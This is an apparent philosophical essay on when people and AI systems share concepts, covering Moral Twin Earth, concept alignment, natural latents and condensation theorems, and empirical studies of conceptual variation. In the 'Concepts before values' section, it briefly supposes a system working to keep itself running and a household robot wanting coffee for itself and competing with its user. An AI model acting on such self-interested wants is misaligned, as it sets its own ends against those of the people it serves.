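Externalism suggests one account of when two people share an evaluative concept. In the 1980s the American philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that "good" works much as Putnam thought "water" does, referring to whatever natural property causally regulates people's use of the word. People could then be badly mistaken about what is good and still have the concept, just as speakers in 1750 had the concept of water without knowing its chemistry.

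Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied in the early 1990s with a variation on Twin Earth. The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth use "good" and "right" much as people on Earth do, to decide what to do and to assess one another's conduct, and they normally act on their conclusions. But different properties regulate the words on the two planets. Horgan and Timmons stipulate that on Earth these are the properties that some consequentialist theory describes, so that what is right depends on what has the best results. On Moral Twin Earth, they are the properties that a theory of duties describes, on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. Horgan and Timmons explain this difference by saying that the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth have a different temperament, more prone to guilt and less prone to sympathy.

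Suppose visitors arrive from Earth. If they and the locals argued about water, the dispute would end once both sides learned the chemistry and realized they were using one word for two liquids. Now suppose a visitor says it is right to break a solemn promise whenever this does slightly more good, and a local says it is wrong. Horgan and Timmons expect most people to judge that these two really disagree. On Boyd's theory they might not disagree, because each could be saying something true about a different property.

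If that verdict is correct, two communities can share the concept *good* even though different properties regulate their use of the word. They seem to share the word's role in deciding what to do and in judging others. The British philosopher R. M. Hare made a similar argument in 1952. He imagined a missionary among cannibals who apply a certain word to people who collect many scalps. The missionary translates the word as "good" because the cannibals use it to commend, and concludes that they disagree with him about whom to commend. The verdict is also a problem for the view that thinkers must be linked to share a concept, since the two planets had no contact before the visitors came.

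Some philosophers respond as Hare did, by treating moral judgements mainly as expressions of attitude. The disagreement is then a clash between what the two sides favour. But if each king only wanted his own planet's affairs run in his own way, their attitudes wouldn't clash, because both could be satisfied. To disagree, they must have attitudes about what everyone should do, including people on the other planet.

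Defenders of moral facts can keep the verdict by arguing that something other than causal regulation fixes what "good" refers to. Ralph Wedgwood appeals to the concept's role in practical reasoning, and Mark van Roojen holds that some properties are more natural candidates for reference than others. If either is right, "good" might refer to the same property on both planets, and at least one community would be badly wrong about it. That consequence seems tolerable, but these defenders have to give up the close parallel with "water".

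David Plunkett and Tim Sundell deny that disagreement requires a shared concept. Two sports fans who agree on all the facts about a racehorse can still argue over whether it was a great athlete. They are arguing over how to use the word "athlete", perhaps because it matters whom people honour. The visitor and the local might likewise disagree about which concept should guide conduct. Janice Dowell doubts that the verdict is good evidence, because speakers' intuitions are informative only about words in their own language, and nobody speaks the language of Moral Twin Earth.

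I think Dowell's point weakens the case as evidence about what words mean, but it matters less for explaining cooperation. Whether or not "good" means the same on both planets, the visitor and the local can't both have their way about the promise, and each can see that the other is using "good" to settle what to do about it.

### Concepts before values

Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people can't attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values (value alignment) until those systems understand the world through the same concepts that people use. In their example, a young child and an adult watch someone pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. The child thinks the tall glass contains more. The researchers say the child lacks the adult's concept of volume, so the two may find it hard to agree on a fair way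 to share the juice.

The child and the adult may well have the same concept of fairness, and both may say that each person should get the same amount. If the child uses "amount" to mean the height of the juice, they have different goals. But the child may have the concept of an amount and a mistaken conception of it, as Burge's patient had of arthritis. In that case they share a goal, and the child needs to learn that the height of the juice also depends on the width of the glass.

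The claim that concepts must come first is false for parallel wants. A system could work to keep itself running, much as people try to stay alive, without any human concept of life or death. A strict analogy between the two wants would be enough to make them parallel. But people rarely want such a system to have parallel wants. If Ana wants coffee, her household robot should want Ana to have coffee, since a robot that wanted coffee for itself would compete with her for it.

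If sharing a value means using the same evaluative concept, the claim is trivially true, because a system must have a concept in order to share it. Moral Twin Earth suggests that a system could share the concept "fair", using it to assess actions and choose between them as people do, and still favour quite different actions. Rane and colleagues observe that people often disagree violently about values even though they already conceive of the world in similar ways.

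The claim is most useful for shared goals, though sharing a goal doesn't require everything that "the same concepts" suggests. Rane and colleagues cite a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, and they blame its failure to understand that people sometimes cross a street away from a crosswalk. If a car counts only people on crosswalks as pedestrians, its goal of not hitting "pedestrians" isn't the one its designers intended. To share their goal, the car must count the same people as pedestrians as they do, at least wherever it drives, but its conception of pedestrians can otherwise be very different. A system might also defer, aiming at whatever Ana would count as a fair division of the juice. It could then manage with a poor grasp of fairness, as long as it was right about what Ana would say.

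## When two models of one world must contain the same concepts

A driverless car and its designers could agree on exactly which people are pedestrians, even if the car represents the street in terms that none of the designers would recognise. Quine argued that two theories can make all the same testable predictions but posit entirely different things to explain them. So agreement on predictions doesn't seem to guarantee shared concepts. But Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state conditions under which it guarantees something close to them.

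Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, here called Ana and Ben, who assign the same probabilities to some set of observations. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity that a model posits but nobody observes directly. Let A be Ana's latent variable and B be Ben's. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Ana can be certain, without looking inside Ben's model, that A is a function of B, meaning that each value of B fixes a value of A. If A is a function of B, Ben can in principle express in his own terms anything Ana says about A.

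### Mediation and redundancy

Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the first hundred rolls of a die and the next hundred. A latent variable mediates between the two parts if they are independent for anyone who knows its value:

P(x₁, x₂ | a) = P(x₁ | a) × P(x₂ | a).

If the die may be loaded, early rolls help predict later ones because they are evidence of how it is loaded. Someone who already knew the loading would learn nothing about the later rolls from the earlier ones, so the loading mediates between them. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' variables to mediate because people who build such models usually want them to explain every connection between the observations.

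A latent variable A is redundant over two parts of the observations, X₁ and X₂, if either part alone is enough to work out its value. That is, A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The colour of a bicycle is redundant over a photograph of it, since any small patch of the frame shows the colour.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an approximate example. A physicist can estimate it from any moderately large region of the gas. Once she knows it, she can learn almost nothing more about the particles in one region from the positions and speeds of those in a distant region.

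Suppose Ana and Ben make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that Ana's variable A and Ben's variable B each mediate between X₁ and X₂. Then, by the theorem, Ana can guarantee that A is a function of B if and only if A is a natural latent.

### Two photographs of a lamp

Two cameras photograph a lamp that is equally likely to be red or green. Both photographs show the right colour. Each is sharp or blurred with equal probability, independently of the other. Each photograph therefore contains one shared bit (the colour) and one private bit (the blur). Ana's latent variable is the colour. It is redundant, because either photograph shows it. It also mediates between the photographs, because someone who knows the colour learns nothing about one photograph from the other.

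Ben may explain the photographs differently, but they must be independent given the value of his variable, B. Suppose that, given one value of B, the lamp is red with probability p. Each photograph then shows red with probability p, and since they are independent given that value, both show red with probability p². But the two photographs always show the same colour, so both show red with probability p. The equation p = p² holds only if p is 0 or 1, so each value of B determines the colour, however many values B has.

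The general proof has the same form. If A is redundant, then f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂). This is a fact about the observations, so it holds in Ben's model as well as Ana's. Given any value of B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if neither varies. A therefore has just one value for each value of B.

Ben's variable may also contain more than Ana's. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of a loaded die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. The paper concludes that if a pattern of activation in the network mediates between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, it must approximately encode the die's loading, perhaps along with much else.

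If B is also redundant, the argument works in both directions, so A and B determine each other. This avoids the drift that affected similarity above a threshold. In a long chain of people who agree on predictions and whose variables are all natural latents over the same observations, the theorem applies directly to the first and last person, so errors don't build up.

Redundancy is also necessary because Ana's guarantee has to cover every mediating variable Ben might use. He could let B be an exact copy of X₁. Given B, nothing about X₁ would remain uncertain, so X₁ would trivially be independent of X₂. For the guarantee to hold, A must be a function of X₁. Ben could equally copy X₂, so A must be a function of X₂ too.

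Translation is guaranteed only if Ana's variable is redundant, but it can sometimes succeed without redundancy. Suppose her variable records the colour and also whether the first photograph is blurred. It still mediates, but it isn't redundant. Ben can work out her variable if his is a copy of the first photograph, but not if his records only the colour. The theorem also has to assume that Ana's variable mediates, because otherwise she could choose one that never changes, which would be a function of anything Ben used but would explain nothing.

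### When the observations contain errors

Suppose each photograph now shows the wrong colour 10% of the time, independently of the other. The true colour still mediates, but neither photograph fully reveals it. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. Someone who has seen one photograph is still uncertain about the colour by

H = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.

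If Ben's variable is a copy of the first photograph, it leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Ana's. Wentworth and Lorell prove only that if mediation is exact and either observation leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about A, then any mediating B leaves at most 2ε bits. Here that bound is 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing, since the colour has only 1 bit of uncertainty in total.

Taking more photographs solves the problem. Suppose each camera takes several photographs of the same lamp, with independent errors.

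| Photographs per camera | Uncertainty that one camera leaves (bits) | Guaranteed limit for any mediating B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

This wouldn't work if a tinted lens spoiled every photograph from one camera in the same way.

Wentworth and Lorell give a similar example with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side she noted, almost all of it from coins that are nearly fair. The bias mediates between the batches, so by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side she noted.

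### Descriptions that are easy to consult

A natural latent is a single variable that every part of the observations reveals. Most bodies of knowledge also contain facts that bear on some questions but not others. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) deals with these more complicated cases.

In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) contrasts condensation with ordinary compression, which makes a whole description as short as possible. A reader typically has to unpack a compressed file before reading any of it. Eisenstat asks instead how much of a description someone has to read to answer a particular set of questions.

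Demski imagines an information desk that keeps its answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a tag for any of them. The aim is to keep the amount of text fetched small, however much is stored. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so it is better to put those in one notebook with both tags. If each subject's notebook covered them separately, the clerk would fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asked about both. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski calls the aim "local relevance", meaning that a small part of the information is enough to answer a typical question.

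In the formal version, the questions are variables X₁, ..., Xₙ, which Eisenstat calls the given variables, and the notebooks are latent variables. The scope of a latent variable is the set of given variables it helps to reconstruct. For any set Q of given variables, the conditioned score is the sum of the entropies of the latent variables whose scopes overlap Q. Each latent variable's entropy is conditional on the latent variables whose scopes strictly contain its own, because the clerk will have fetched those as well. The score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the variables in Q. A condensation is perfect if the score equals that joint entropy for every Q.

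*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner 2026) gives an example that is easy to check by hand. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Then each of three words is "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools, again with equal probability. The topic and the three word choices each contribute one bit, for a total of 4. The table shows how many bits each of three ways to store this information uses.

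| Question about | Minimum | Store each word separately | Share the topic among all three words | Share the topic only between words 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| all three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the arrangement in which all three words share the topic always reaches the minimum. The topic is also a natural latent, because any one word reveals it and the words are independent given the topic.

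### The objectivity theorem

According to *A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026), a condensation is perfect exactly when it meets two conditions, which resemble redundancy and mediation. First, each given variable in a latent variable's scope must be enough on its own to determine that latent variable. Second, the latent variables must depend on one another only through those with wider scopes.

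Suppose Ana and Ben both have perfect condensations of the same given variables. Then for each scope, Ana's latent variables at that scope and all wider ones, taken together, determine Ben's, and vice versa. But Ana and Ben need not divide up the information in the same way at every scope. For example, suppose Ana records the choice of the first word as 0 for "cat" or "hammer" and 1 for "dog" or "saw", while Ben records 0 for "cat" or "saw" and 1 for "dog" or "hammer". Ben's bit alone gives no information about Ana's, but both of them also record the topic, and anyone who knows the topic can convert one bit into the other.

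Perfect condensations are rare. The objectivity theorem, Theorem 6.8 of Eisenstat's paper, covers imperfect ones. It limits how uncertain someone can be about some of Ana's latent variables if they know certain of Ben's. The limit depends on how well the observations determine the latent variables, and on how much the latent variables still depend on one another given those with wider scopes. Gillen and Chiang explain that some of the information in one of Ana's variables may be spread across neighbouring variables in Ben's model, so it often helps to consider a somewhat larger group of his variables.

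Whether single concepts correspond is a further question. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) defines a class of "almost perfect" condensations but doesn't give full theorems or proofs about them. He expects Ana's and Ben's latent variables to match one to one if the scopes differ enough from one another. Otherwise, he expects a small set of Ben's variables to determine each of Ana's.

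Eisenstat's simplest example of the looser relation is a random walk, which goes up or down by a fixed amount at each step. Ana summarises the walk by recording its position at a point near the middle, then at a point within each half, and so on. Ben does the same but cuts the walk at different points. None of Ben's variables has to match Ana's first one, but he can estimate it fairly confidently from a few of his own together. Eisenstat expects a similar problem when one latent variable describes the rough shape of a tree and another describes the shape of one of its branches. Unless the tree is much larger than the branch, an observer may not be able to work out the tree's shape without looking at that branch.

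In one follow-up, Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of the agreement between two condensations. Another follow-up, *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions*, proves that a score close to the minimum implies most of the conditions in Eisenstat's new definition, and that the reverse holds under a stronger assumption.

### Near agreement and new theories

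The theorem about natural latents requires Ana and Ben to make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. In 2024, the post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* showed that a weaker requirement can fail badly. Someone sends a random message of a million bits through a channel. Ana is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input, and Ben is almost certain that the message arrives intact. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would change either one's mind, which is little compared with the million bits in the message. But Ana has nothing to explain, so she needs no latent variable, while Ben's latent variable is the whole message.

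The post admits that Ana's and Ben's expectations are intuitively very different, and that bits of evidence, the usual measure of the difference, may be the wrong one. It also proposes a way of building natural latents that does give a limit for near agreement, though it calls the limit mediocre. One reader objected that such jumps are nothing to worry about, because a short paper about a decisive experiment can change how researchers think about a whole system.

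Philosophers face this problem when theories change. A chemist in 1750 and a chemist today agree about how water freezes and boils, but only the modern one expects an electric current to split it into hydrogen and oxygen. Wentworth and Lorell argue that two agents need to agree about only two parts of the world. If the old theory predicted both parts correctly, and the new theory's latent variables explain all the connections between them, a natural latent of the old theory carries over into the new one. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* adds that the agents may have learned from different sources and may disagree about everything else.

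This reply may preserve something other than the concept of water. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the behaviour of two jugs of liquid from one lake, as far as anyone could test it in 1750. A natural latent has to be a function of each, so it would have the same value for a lake of Putnam's XYZ, which behaves just like water. The variable that carries over therefore seems to represent what water and XYZ have in common. Distinguishing them would require a latent variable based on evidence about chemical composition, and the two chemists make different predictions about that evidence. An externalist can still say that the chemist of 1750 was thinking about H₂O, but then the liquid in the lakes determines what his concept refers to, and the theorem plays no part.

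### Who chooses the observations

Both theories start from a given set of variables. Wentworth and Lorell say that Ana and Ben must agree on some way to divide the observations. Demski reports that Eisenstat avoided the word "observable" because dividing experience into variables already requires concepts. On this reading, the given variables can be concepts the thinkers already have, and the theorem shows how new concepts come to agree if the old ones do, but not how the old ones came to agree.

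The choice makes a practical difference. Kirchner looked for shared concepts in small language models, using positions in a text as the given variables. With 50,000 openings of children's stories, some features of the models took less storage than recording every position separately. The best of them recorded whether the story began "once upon a time there was a". With random passages from the web, no feature noticeably reduced storage. Kirchner concludes that any shared concepts in ordinary writing don't line up with fixed positions, not that there are none, and he suggests trying phrases or clauses instead. He stresses that he hasn't tested the agreement theorem itself. To test it, he proposes training two sparse autoencoders (networks that extract features from a language model's activations) from different random starting points and checking whether they find the same concepts.

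Proving what follows if two agents have natural latents also doesn't show that minds will form them. Jenner, Lang and Chan, in *Natural Abstractions*, separate the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an informal argument for the hypothesis. A natural latent contains the least information that explains the connection between the observations, so a system with limited capacity would tend to use it. It also contains the most information that every observation reveals, which suits a system that can't rely on any single observation.

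*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that abstractions depend on the observer. The theorem is compatible with some of this. If a bee's observations include ultraviolet patterns on petals and a gardener's don't, the two can have different natural latents, each valid for its own data. Demski says that Eisenstat wants a theory of what agents have in common that doesn't single out one correct way to describe the world. But he adds that the mathematics so far does pick out a correct set of latent variables for each set of given variables.

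### Concepts that fit the conditions badly

Many concepts are not redundant over any obvious pair of observations. Arthritis may explain why aching joints and certain blood test results go together, but neither alone is enough for a diagnosis. A doctor can reduce the uncertainty by collecting many findings into two groups, as with the photographs, but only if the errors in the findings are independent.

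*Why Care About Natural Latents?* concedes that concepts like *car* and *tree* probably need structures built from several natural latents. A related post, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, starts by asking what makes the redness of a marker pen the same as that of a car. Redness may be a natural latent over the parts of the pen and also over the parts of the car, but these are different sets of observations. The simple theorem can match Ana's variable for the pen with Ben's, but it doesn't show that either of them has a general concept of red.

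Condensation allows more structure, but Demski points out that some data have no perfect condensation or even an approximate one. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and a third variable records whether they match, any two of the three variables are independent, so they have no information in common that could be recovered from each. A perfect condensation could therefore have no shared latent variables and would have to store 1 bit separately for each given variable. But any two of the variables determine the third, so answering a question about all three requires only 2 bits, while separate storage uses 3.

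Demski also doubts the rule about fetching notebooks. If visitors asked only one question at a time, the most efficient system would be to write a separate answer to each, and nobody would need a notebook on differential equations. The theorem assumes that visitors ask several questions together and that clerks fetch everything with a matching tag. Demski finds these assumptions hard to justify except by their results.

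### Working out one variable from another

Even when A and B determine each other exactly, a thinker who has one may be unable to work out the other. Suppose Ana's variable is the number 8,633 and Ben's is the pair of primes 89 and 97, whose product is 8,633. Each determines the other, but a rational person can accept that a certain number is 8,633 and doubt that it is 89 × 97, so by Frege's constraint these are different thoughts. If the primes had several hundred digits each, Ben could multiply them instantly on an ordinary computer, but nobody knows a practical way for Ana to use one to recover the primes from their product.

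Wentworth and Lorell claim only that natural latents are translatable in principle, and Demski says that condensation ignores how much computation is needed. Both theories therefore treat anything a perfect calculator could work out as already available, so they face the difficulty that mathematics posed for Stalnaker. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) proves a stricter kind of result for machine learning, that concepts are recoverable up to a simple linear transformation. Such transformations are easy to compute, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but someone who hasn't done the conversion can still believe that it is 40 °C and doubt that it is 104 °F.

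Ana and Ben also need to know which of their variables correspond. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, and that this is hard. It is presumably harder when there are more candidates. As evidence that people's concepts converge, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must have picked out most of the possible referents beforehand. If Ana and Ben have likewise formed the same few candidates, she may only have to point at the lamp and say "red" a few times for him to pick the right one.

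## How far people's concepts agree

Wentworth and Lorell prove what follows if Ana and Ben make the same predictions, but they don't show how often two people's concepts match. Psychologists can't inspect concepts directly, so they have tried to find out by asking people about the things the concepts cover or by recording their brain activity.

### Chickens, whales and penguins

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a penguin is more similar to a chicken or to a whale. Half judged animals and half judged politicians. Each participant had one target, such as the finch, and compared it with 36 pairs of other animals or politicians, seeing every pair twice.

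Participants gave the same answer both times for 88% of the pairs, so they weren't guessing. To count the variants of each concept, the researchers sorted people into groups with similar answers. Their statistical method favours fewer groups and adds another only if it improves the fit to the answers enough. They set the expected noise so that two people in the same group would agree about 88% of the time, matching how often one person gave the same answer twice. Roughly, two people count as having different variants only if their answers differ by more than one person's inconsistency could explain.

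With about 100 people per word, the method found 5 to 13 variants for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. To estimate how many variants their sample had missed, Marti and colleagues borrowed a formula that ecologists use to count species. In its basic form, if n people fall into S groups, of which f₁ have one member and f₂ have two, the estimated total is

S + [(n − 1)/n] × f₁²/(2f₂).

If many groups have only one member, a larger sample would probably reveal more groups. For example, if 100 people fall into ten groups, including four with one member and two with two members, the estimated total number of groups is 10 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 14. A refined version of the formula gave between about 5 and 50 concept variants per word. The chance that two random people had the same variant was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

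In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes or no to 105 questions about each of two animals or two politicians, such as "Is a finch smart?" Their answers gave 6 to 11 variants for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people who disagree about this may differ over what "graceful" means rather than over seals.

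Stable differences between people's concepts seem well supported, but the number found depends on the questions asked, and Marti and colleagues expect that more questions would reveal more variants. They also report that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across words, and conclude that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. These figures can't be simple rates of agreement, because if a proportion p of a large group chooses one of two answers, two random members agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half.

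Another difficulty is that participants may have judged similarity in different respects. One person may liken penguins to chickens because both are birds, and another may liken them to whales because both swim, even if the two people know the same facts about penguins. The psychologist Gary Lupyan and his co-authors found that some people give more weight to biological kinds than others do, even given identical instructions. People who showed this bias when judging animals tended to show a similar one when judging artefacts. So some of the variation probably comes from people's general habits of comparison rather than from their concepts of a penguin.

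Marti's participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. They typically guessed about two thirds on questions where the true figure ranged from almost 0% to about 80%, and guessed higher only where nearly everyone agreed. Marti and colleagues conclude that people wrongly believe others share their meanings. But the guesses were about answers, and a person can misjudge how others will answer without having any view about what those people mean.

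### Definitions as points in space

Fixed questions can miss whatever the researchers didn't think to ask. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, had 125 people define nine concepts in their own words, with 100 to 150 characters per definition. The concepts were *plant*, *flower*, *rose*, *clothing*, *jacket*, *blazer*, *game*, *board game* and *chess*. A language model converted each definition into a sentence embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together.

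The distance between two people's definitions is (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Durstewitz and Buehler define a concept's sharedness as 1 minus the average distance between two people. They then model each distance as this average, plus a contribution from each of the two people, plus a remainder. If the contributions have variance τ² and the remainders have variance σ², the concept's idiosyncrasy is

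I = 2τ²/(2τ² + σ²).

Idiosyncrasy is high when some people's definitions are consistently far from everyone else's.

Sharedness ranged from 0.787 for *plant* to 0.847 for *jacket*, but this doesn't mean that people share about 80% of a concept. Even definitions of a rose and a jacket had an average cosine of 0.330, which would give a sharedness of 0.665. Two definitions of a plant were on average slightly less alike than a definition of a rose and one of a flower, which would score 0.798. The order of the nine concepts was similar when Durstewitz and Buehler used two other language models, but the absolute values are hard to interpret.

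Idiosyncrasy ranged from 0.646 to 0.725, which Durstewitz and Buehler take as support for stable personal representations. But each person defined each concept only once. A hasty or oddly worded definition would also be far from all the others, even if its author would have written a more ordinary one the next day. Repeating the task with the same people would help show whether the differences are stable.

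Participants also chose which of two descriptions better matched their understanding of each concept. For *plant*, one choice was between a tall oak in a wild forest and a small orchid in a pot. Durstewitz and Buehler predicted that people would choose whichever description was closer to their own definition. This prediction was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When participants saw some of the questions again, they repeated their earlier choices 89.3% of the time, which sets a rough upper limit on how well any prediction could do.

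Another participant's definition predicted the choices almost as well, at 60.6% accuracy. The difference of 2.4 percentage points is statistically reliable, but it accounts for less than a fifth of the improvement over random guessing. Many of the choices were also lopsided, such as a question about chess on which 112 of 118 people chose the same description. Based on the published counts, always picking the more popular option would have been right about 72% of the time. So the definitions contain only a little information about what is particular to each person.

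A larger study, *Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings Through the Construction of Individualized Models* (Johns, 2024), used people's everyday writing instead of asking them for definitions. It built a separate model of word meanings for each of 500 Reddit users, from at least 3.8 million words by each user. The models differed significantly between users. Durstewitz and Buehler object that people who write about different topics will use a word in different contexts even if they understand it the same way.

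### Abstract words in the brain

Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, studied 20 adults and found that they differed more over more abstract words, both in how they rated the words' relatedness in meaning and in their patterns of brain activity on functional MRI scans. The 90 words were Chinese nouns ranging from names of physical objects to words like "relationship" and "effect", according to Concepticon's *Concept list Wang 2021 90*. One might expect this result, because people can point to a jacket when they teach the word but can't point to an effect.

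Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*, report that brain activity was less consistent across people for more concrete nouns, the opposite of what Wang and Bi found. They scanned three groups of 44, 44 and 23 people, who rated how familiar they were with a total of 806 nouns. In one network of brain regions, the correlations between concreteness and consistency were −0.65, −0.46 and −0.38. The result held after the researchers controlled for word frequency and the age at which people learn each word. They suggest that social and emotional experience constrains abstract concepts much as sensory experience constrains concrete ones. Their results are from a conference abstract, but the study had many more words and participants than Wang and Bi's.

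Two people's brain patterns can also match poorly because neither person's pattern is stable. Botch and Finn, in *Neural representations of concrete concepts enable identification of individuals*, studied people who had each listened to four stories in a scanner. Patterns for concrete language were stable within each person and distinctive enough to identify them, while patterns for abstract language varied even within one person. The scans in Wang and Bi's study may therefore match less for abstract words even if people have no settled personal meanings for them.

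Neither result would settle whether people share a concept, because different vehicles can carry the same content.

### Colour and shape without sight

Locke thought that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might suppose that "yellow" describes their texture. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The table gives the correlation between the two groups' sortings, and a score for how easily and consistently sighted people could describe their own piles in words.

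| Sorted by | Correlation between groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The blind and sighted groups agreed least about colour, although it was the easiest feature to describe. They should have agreed about it most if blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people infer most of what they know about appearance from the kind of animal and where it lives. Someone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have feathers and wings, but not red breasts. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, replied that sighted people's language is little help with typical animal colours. If they are right, the low correlation for colour doesn't rule out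 learning from descriptions, because people may rarely mention colours that they could easily describe.

Blind and sighted people's average rankings of animals by size were nearly identical, but individual blind people made fewer distinctions. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* gives the example that both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted ranked bears above cows.

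Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, asked blind and sighted adults about the colours of things like bananas and cars. Blind participants were less likely to know that bananas are yellow, but both groups judged two bananas more likely to share a colour than two cars, and made similar inferences about unfamiliar objects. Blind participants could also explain in detail why things have the colours they do. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, 19 blind and 59 sighted adults gave highly correlated estimates of how many colours various artefacts have. Both groups expected more colours in a book of fairy tales than in an instruction manual, and explained this by what the makers intended.

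People can learn what colours are and how they behave without seeing any. A blind person still has to rely on others to pick out yellow things by sight, much as Putnam relied on foresters to pick out elms. She has the concept *yellow* if having it requires only knowing which inferences to draw, or belonging to a community whose word refers to yellow, but not if it requires being able to recognise yellow.

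### Different concepts or different conceptions

A holist can say that Marti's groups have different concepts of a penguin, and can expect further questions to keep splitting the groups. A follower of Burge can say that the groups have one concept but different conceptions of penguins. The psychologist Susan Gelman, quoted in Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, thinks that "something" is shared but that what people attach to a word varies more than researchers had thought. Durstewitz and Buehler assume a view like Burge's from the start, and use his word "conception" for what they measure. A similarity theorist can say that people share concepts to a greater or lesser degree, without needing groups or a single concept.

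The experiments don't settle which of these readings is right, partly because many of their questions have no correct answer. No expert can show that a seal isn't graceful, or that a penguin is really more like a whale. Questions that people can get wrong would be more useful.

Burge's patient gave up his belief when the doctor corrected him, rather than keeping it and changing only his vocabulary. On Burge's view, a man who says that whales are fish should likewise give up his belief when a zoologist corrects him, and should add that anyone who still says so is mistaken. A holist can reply, as internalists do, that the man's concept changed without his noticing. That reply is less convincing if people consistently retract what they said and attribute their past mistakes to facts they didn't know.

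Similarity theory, which treats sharing a concept as a matter of degree, suggests that people whose other answers differ greatly from the zoologist's should be less ready to treat what she says as a correction. On Burge's view, this difference shouldn't matter unless someone understands so little that he lacks the concept altogether, like the man who wants to spend June in Arthritis. Researchers could test this by using Marti's questions to measure how much people's answers differ, then correcting a factual mistake the same people make and recording how readily they treat it as a correction.

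Deference should also vary with the subject. Burge's view predicts that people with very different conceptions of whales will let zoologists settle which animals are whales. There is less reason to expect deference about *game*, since few people think anyone is an expert on what counts as a game. People also sometimes defer to different authorities for different purposes. In 1893 the US Supreme Court counted the tomato as a vegetable for tax purposes, holding that the law should follow the word's ordinary meaning. A cook can call a tomato a vegetable, accept that botanists call it a fruit, and think neither use is wrong. If most differences between people were like this, explaining them should end the argument without anyone retracting anything.

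Persistent misunderstandings would be the best evidence for different concepts. If two people differ only in what they believe about penguins, telling each other what they know should gradually remove the difference. If they have different concepts, they may go on drawing different conclusions from the same sentences even after exchanging all the facts. Lupyan and his co-authors paired people for a task in which one had to communicate an item to the other. Pairs whose members differed in their bias towards biological kinds were less likely to succeed. A similarity theorist would expect this, but a follower of Burge can answer that people who share a concept may have different conceptions of it, so a clue that suits one person may mislead the other.

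An extension of the task could help distinguish these explanations. After each mistake, the experimenter would tell both partners which item the speaker had in mind and why the clue seemed apt. If the partners soon stopped making mistakes, even with new items, they had probably lacked only information about each other's conceptions. If the mistakes persisted, and were more frequent in pairs whose answers were further apart, that would favour a similarity theory over Burge's. The feedback would matter because people who expect two thirds of others to agree with them have little reason to ask what a partner meant.

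## Whether an AI system's words carry human concepts

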